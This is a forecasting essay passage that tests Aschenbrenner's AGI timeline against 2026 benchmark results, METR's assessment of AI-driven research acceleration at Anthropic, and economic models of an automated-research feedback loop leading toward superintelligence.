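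In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or amateurish quality. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a pass rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting in November 2026, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond exams, because the projects are long and involve many kinds of files, and people judge the results. It also shows that an employer can learn little from a general index. GPT-6 Astra is only five points behind Fable 5.2 on the ECI (169 against 174) but completes half as many projects.

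Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the forecast depends on whether progress is measured in percentage points or odds. Another gain of 38.8 percentage points would bring the best model to 80% by late 2027. The odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, and another increase by the same factor would bring the score to 95%. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones models can already do, which would make both forecasts too high. Even a score of 95% would leave out much of what a remote employee does, because each project comes with a written brief and a clear end. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, keep track of it for months and learn from colleagues.

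### The predictions of a wall

In Patel's 2023 dialogue, the Skeptic estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ FLOP of training before it could reliably write a scientific paper, which is more than eight OOMs above the largest known training run to date. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. One paper doesn't establish reliability, and mathematics suits AI better than most sciences do, but an estimate that far off gives no support for a late date.

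The Navier–Stokes result supports the same conclusion, but it took a lot of computation. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is as much work as one agent running nonstop for about 100 years. The proof passed a computer check, but there is a dispute over how much of the idea came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

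Shukla's 2025 claim that another tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two points has proved a poor forecast of ability. He based it on a benchmark where leading models already scored near the maximum. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, where they had much more room to improve, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. His narrower claim, that scale alone no longer leads to AGI, is harder to judge because no company has tried scale alone. All the models that made these gains also had extensive post-training.

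Sutskever's "peak data" speech of December 2024 has held up better than its critics admit. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, apart from GPT-4.5, so people who sensed a wall inside the company had noticed a real slowdown. The release of o3 within months proved wrong those who thought AI progress as a whole had stopped. Pretraining had also recovered by the spring of 2026, contrary to some expectations, though the recovery may have depended on new kinds of data, as Sutskever had thought it would have to.

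Marcus's complaint that GPT-4 did very few things reliably still partly applies to later models. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the best model of November 2026 consistently answered 92% of the question families correctly. It was far more reliable than earlier models, but a remote worker who sometimes failed at one in 13 kinds of simple request would need supervision.

### What has to wait until the end of 2027

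The deadline for Aschenbrenner's central forecast is more than a year away. At one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, effective compute at the end of 2026 should be about 3.8 OOMs above GPT-4's, and the last OOM is still to come. Outsiders cannot check even the growth so far without compute figures from the companies. A single disclosed run of more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would put training compute inside his range.

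The two jumps also can't be compared yet. The comparison requires a measure that covers GPT-2, GPT-4 and the models of late 2027, but ordinary benchmarks saturate too soon and METR's time horizon is unreliable above 16 hours. Unless someone builds longer tasks soon, forecasters may reach the deadline with no agreed way to tell whether the second jump was as large as the first.

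## Whether a further jump reaches general intelligence and superintelligence

Even if effective compute reaches five orders of magnitude above GPT-4's on schedule, Aschenbrenner's forecast also requires that this be enough to produce an automated AI researcher, and that such researchers then bring about superintelligence within a year or so.

### How far is GPT-4 from an automated researcher?

Trend data show how fast effective compute is growing, but not how much of it an AI would need to do an AI researcher's job. A critic can fairly ask why that would take about five OOMs beyond GPT-4 and not three, seven or ten. Aschenbrenner answers by comparing models to schoolchildren. If about five OOMs took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, another five should take them to the level of a researcher. But he chose the intervals on that scale himself, so it can't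 establish how many OOMs are needed.

He also argues that the job is easier than it sounds. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, and some of the field's biggest advances were very simple. One of them, the residual connection, just adds a layer's input to its output. But a one-line change can be hard to find among thousands of others that don't work. And if research were that easy for a smart high-schooler, thousands of copies of GPT-4 should have managed some of it in 2023.

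Aschenbrenner's better reply is to spread the uncertainty over OOMs, as in his "this decade or bust" argument, so that a few years of fast growth cover many of the possibilities. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave a 20% chance to each of five ranges for the effective compute AGI requires. By the end of 2026, effective compute is about four OOMs above GPT-4's and AGI has not arrived, which rules out the lowest range and raises the other four to 25% each. The last two columns show when effective compute would reach the top of each range if it then grew by one OOM or half an OOM a year.

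| OOMs above GPT-4 needed for AGI | Chance in 2023 | Chance at the end of 2026 | At 1 OOM a year | At 0.5 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 20% | 0% | | |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 25% | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 6 to 8 | 20% | 25% | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |
| 8 to 12 | 20% | 25% | End of 2034 | End of 2042 |
| More than 12, or no amount | 20% | 25% | Later or never | Later or never |

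The forecaster should give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 at the faster rate and a 25% chance at the slower one, both high enough to take seriously. But the chance by the end of 2027 is only about 12% even at the faster rate, because effective compute would cover just half of the range from four to six OOMs. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by then has to put over half of the remaining probability between four and five OOMs, and no trend supports that.

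The starting probabilities are also guesses. Someone who shares Patel's worry about learning on the job might put 70% in the last row and 10% in each of the three above it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would then drop to 20%, even at the faster rate.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

An AI researcher's job consists of many tasks, and models will not master all of them at the same level of effective compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%.

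The odds of success rose 2.9-fold in those seven months. If they keep rising at that pace, the success rate will reach 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December. That would be fast progress, but on tasks that take an afternoon, whereas a research project takes months.

Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

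A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work. METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, on tasks with cleaner instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide to research, but it depends on which tasks people hand to agents. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates progress. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, 46% overstates how often agents would succeed across the whole job.

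### The feedback argument

In the second chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would not stay at the human level for long. Once a company has one automated researcher, it can run a huge number of copies on its existing chips. These copies look for better algorithms, which let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones. Those researchers then find still better algorithms. He expects this to compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is another 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

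Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Economists' models express this with a number called *r*, which Davidson estimates from past data:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If *r* is 1, each doubling of research input doubles efficiency. That doubles the amount of research the same chips can do, so the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of input has to yield more than one doubling of efficiency. In the simplest model, where hardware is fixed and research speed is proportional to efficiency, the time between doublings changes like this:

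time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts with a doubling that takes six months, close to the rate Aschenbrenner uses for the past.

| *r* | First four doublings (months) | Time to a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8.3 years |
| 0.75 | 6, 7.6, 9.5, 12 | 87 years |

None of these cases produces Aschenbrenner's single year, which also requires the new workforce to speed up research at the start. If the first doubling took one month, the three cases would take 5 months, 17 months and 15 years. A large enough workforce could therefore produce a burst of progress even if *r* were somewhat below 1, but the burst would fade.

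Past data do not settle the value of *r*. Suppose efficiency triples each year (1.6 doublings) while a company's research staff doubles and its computing power grows 4.5-fold (2.2 doublings). Counting only staff as the input gives an *r* of 1.6, counting only compute gives 0.7, and weighting both equally gives almost exactly 1. Davidson adds that algorithms whose benefits grow with scale inflate the estimate, because compute would hardly grow during such a burst, but he thinks the error is small.

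### What could slow the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A common assumption is that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that research speed is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed number of chips, quadrupling labor then only doubles research speed. For the loop to accelerate, *r* would have to be above 2 instead of 1.

However, better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This largely removes the bottleneck if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but it helps much less if they need training runs as large as those of the best current models.

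Good ideas also get harder to find. The value of *r* already allows for this on average, but *r* could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. Cotra points out that faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain a higher pace.

The remaining brake is work that AI can't yet speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would be worth to a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and gets no help with the other half:

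8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI also helps with other parts of the job, which would raise the figure, but its code may be wordier than a person's, which would lower it. If the ratio of coding to other work stays fixed, coding eight times as fast would make the researcher only 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant coding would at most double the researcher's speed. Full automation matters so much to Aschenbrenner's argument because it removes this limit.

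### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

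On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

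METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment, so the redactions are no reason to suspect it of bias. But readers can see only a graph and a guess of 80%, and have to trust METR that the rest of the evidence supports that guess.

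The conclusion matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing, the company said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

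### What a doubling implies

If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Aschenbrenner's rates, half an OOM a year each from compute and efficiency, illustrate Cotra's reasoning. AI at Anthropic does not make chips arrive faster, so the whole speedup has to come from efficiency, which would need to improve three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes nine times as much labor.

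| Speedup of researchers' labor | Speedup of algorithmic progress | OOMs of effective compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2.0 |

After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of about 10 times. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more than hiring could achieve, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of 12 times.

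METR's July calculation gives a much smaller speedup. A 2.8-fold speedup for researchers would raise the overall pace by only about a third. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier claim, estimated that a fourfold speedup would make progress 1.75 times as fast, and considered even that speedup very unlikely at the time. Better models since the summer could explain part of the difference. Otherwise, either the gains outside coding are very large or AI accounts for less of the doubling than METR guesses.

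Cotra's naive extrapolation of a compounding speedup reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says a naive reading puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may appear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate without more chips. He argues that a doubling without a shortage of experiment compute rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but that the shortage could still appear later.

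### nostalgebraist's objection

nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, doubts that the doubling came from AI's help at all. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak. If agents had caused a separate speedup on top of the one from reasoning, the leading edge should now be advancing at about four times its original pace. Instead, each company has had one doubling, and Anthropic has moved ahead because it was slightly faster to begin with.

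OpenAI's results fit this view. Its researchers also use agents heavily, yet its models improved no faster from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra than from GPT-4o to o3. An estimate of 1.4 times for the whole industry fits too, because the estimate's baseline already includes OpenAI's earlier speedup.

METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. The dispute is about why Anthropic has kept up the faster pace since then, and METR's main reasons are in the redacted material. The public evidence is consistent with AI making a real contribution, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 80%.

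The next year should help show whether Anthropic's speedup comes mainly from scaling up reasoning training or from AI research assistance. The benefit of scaling up reasoning training should shrink once it uses a large share of a company's compute, so if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall. If AI research assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising with each better model, and OpenAI should see a second speedup.

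### From AGI to superintelligence

The distance from AGI to superintelligence is as uncertain as the distance to AGI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. They set a much higher bar than he does for superintelligence. Such a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times faster.

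They describe four routes, which could all contribute at once. A company could keep scaling up compute, models and data. Researchers could find a new kind of algorithm, which is nearly impossible to forecast. Many AGI systems could work together as an organization. AI could also improve AI, as in Aschenbrenner's loop.

Superintelligence could arrive by the organizational route without any single brilliant model. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work. To do that in one year, a company would need 100,000 copies of an expert-level model running at human speed, or 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, so a company that could run 1,000 copies at first could run 100,000 two years later. The copies would still have to divide up the work and catch each other's mistakes, and identical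 copies may share the same blind spots. Whether such a group would become much more capable than its members is an open question.

AI systems could also improve themselves by means other than better code. They can produce proofs, tools and solved problems that become training data for the next model. Groups of specialized systems could save resources and use them to specialize further. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of self-improvement have already begun, but don't know whether they will lead to explosive growth or stall.

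Among the obstacles they list, the "evaluation problem" bears most directly on the feedback argument. Each round of improvement needs a test that distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A program can check a proof, but nobody has a fast and reliable test of general ability above the human level. Without one, the feedback loop could stall or optimize for the wrong thing. AI could help write and grade the tests, but then its errors might go unnoticed.

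Another obstacle is that today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. If they can't form new ones from raw observations, each model might plateau near human level, although large groups of them could still go further. Physical experiments and chip manufacturing also take time that faster thinking can't eliminate. Finally, accidents, misuse or a public backlash could lead governments to slow development, unless competition between countries prevents it.

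### How feedback and limits change the forecast

The steady-progress assumption fixes the number of OOMs added each year. Feedback would raise that number, while limits on chips, money and data would lower it, and both could begin before 2030. With flat investment and no help from AI, another five OOMs could take ten years. If AI instead tripled Aschenbrenner's rate of efficiency gains, while better chips added 0.17 OOM a year, the total would be:

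0.17 + (3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 OOMs a year

Five OOMs would then take three years, or about 1.7 OOMs a year, even with flat investment. A forecast of one OOM a year lies between the two cases, but it isn't necessarily the most likely outcome, because the rate would not stay at 1.7 if the loop accelerated or ran into diminishing returns.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the two kinds of loop are hard to tell apart at the start. In the simple model above, efficiency doubles for the second time after 11 months if *r* is 1.5 and after 14 months if *r* is 0.75, a difference that noise in current measurements could easily hide. After 28 months, efficiency has grown by a factor of 100,000 in the first case and 11 in the second.
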